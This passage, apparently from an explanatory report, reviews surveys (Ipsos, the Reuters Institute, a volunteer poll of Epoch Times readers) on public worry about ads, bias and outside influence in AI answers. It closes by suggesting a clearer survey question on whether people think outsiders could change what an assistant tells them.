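A few surveys come closer to measuring concern about manipulation. EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of American adults said that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, but that question was about visible advertising. When the Reuters Institute asked who has undue influence on the news, 70% named media owners, 70% politicians and 59% advertisers, according to GIJN, a network of investigative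 journalists, but the question was about news in general, not chatbots. In a poll of Epoch Times readers reported by Pointer, 31% chose "biased or filtered information" as the biggest risk they had met with AI, and 15% chose confident wrong answers. The respondents volunteered, so they don't represent the public, and "biased" could describe a model's ordinary slant as well as a deliberate change. A clearer survey would ask people whether they think an outsider could change what an assistant tells them, and whether they have ever checked an answer for that reason.
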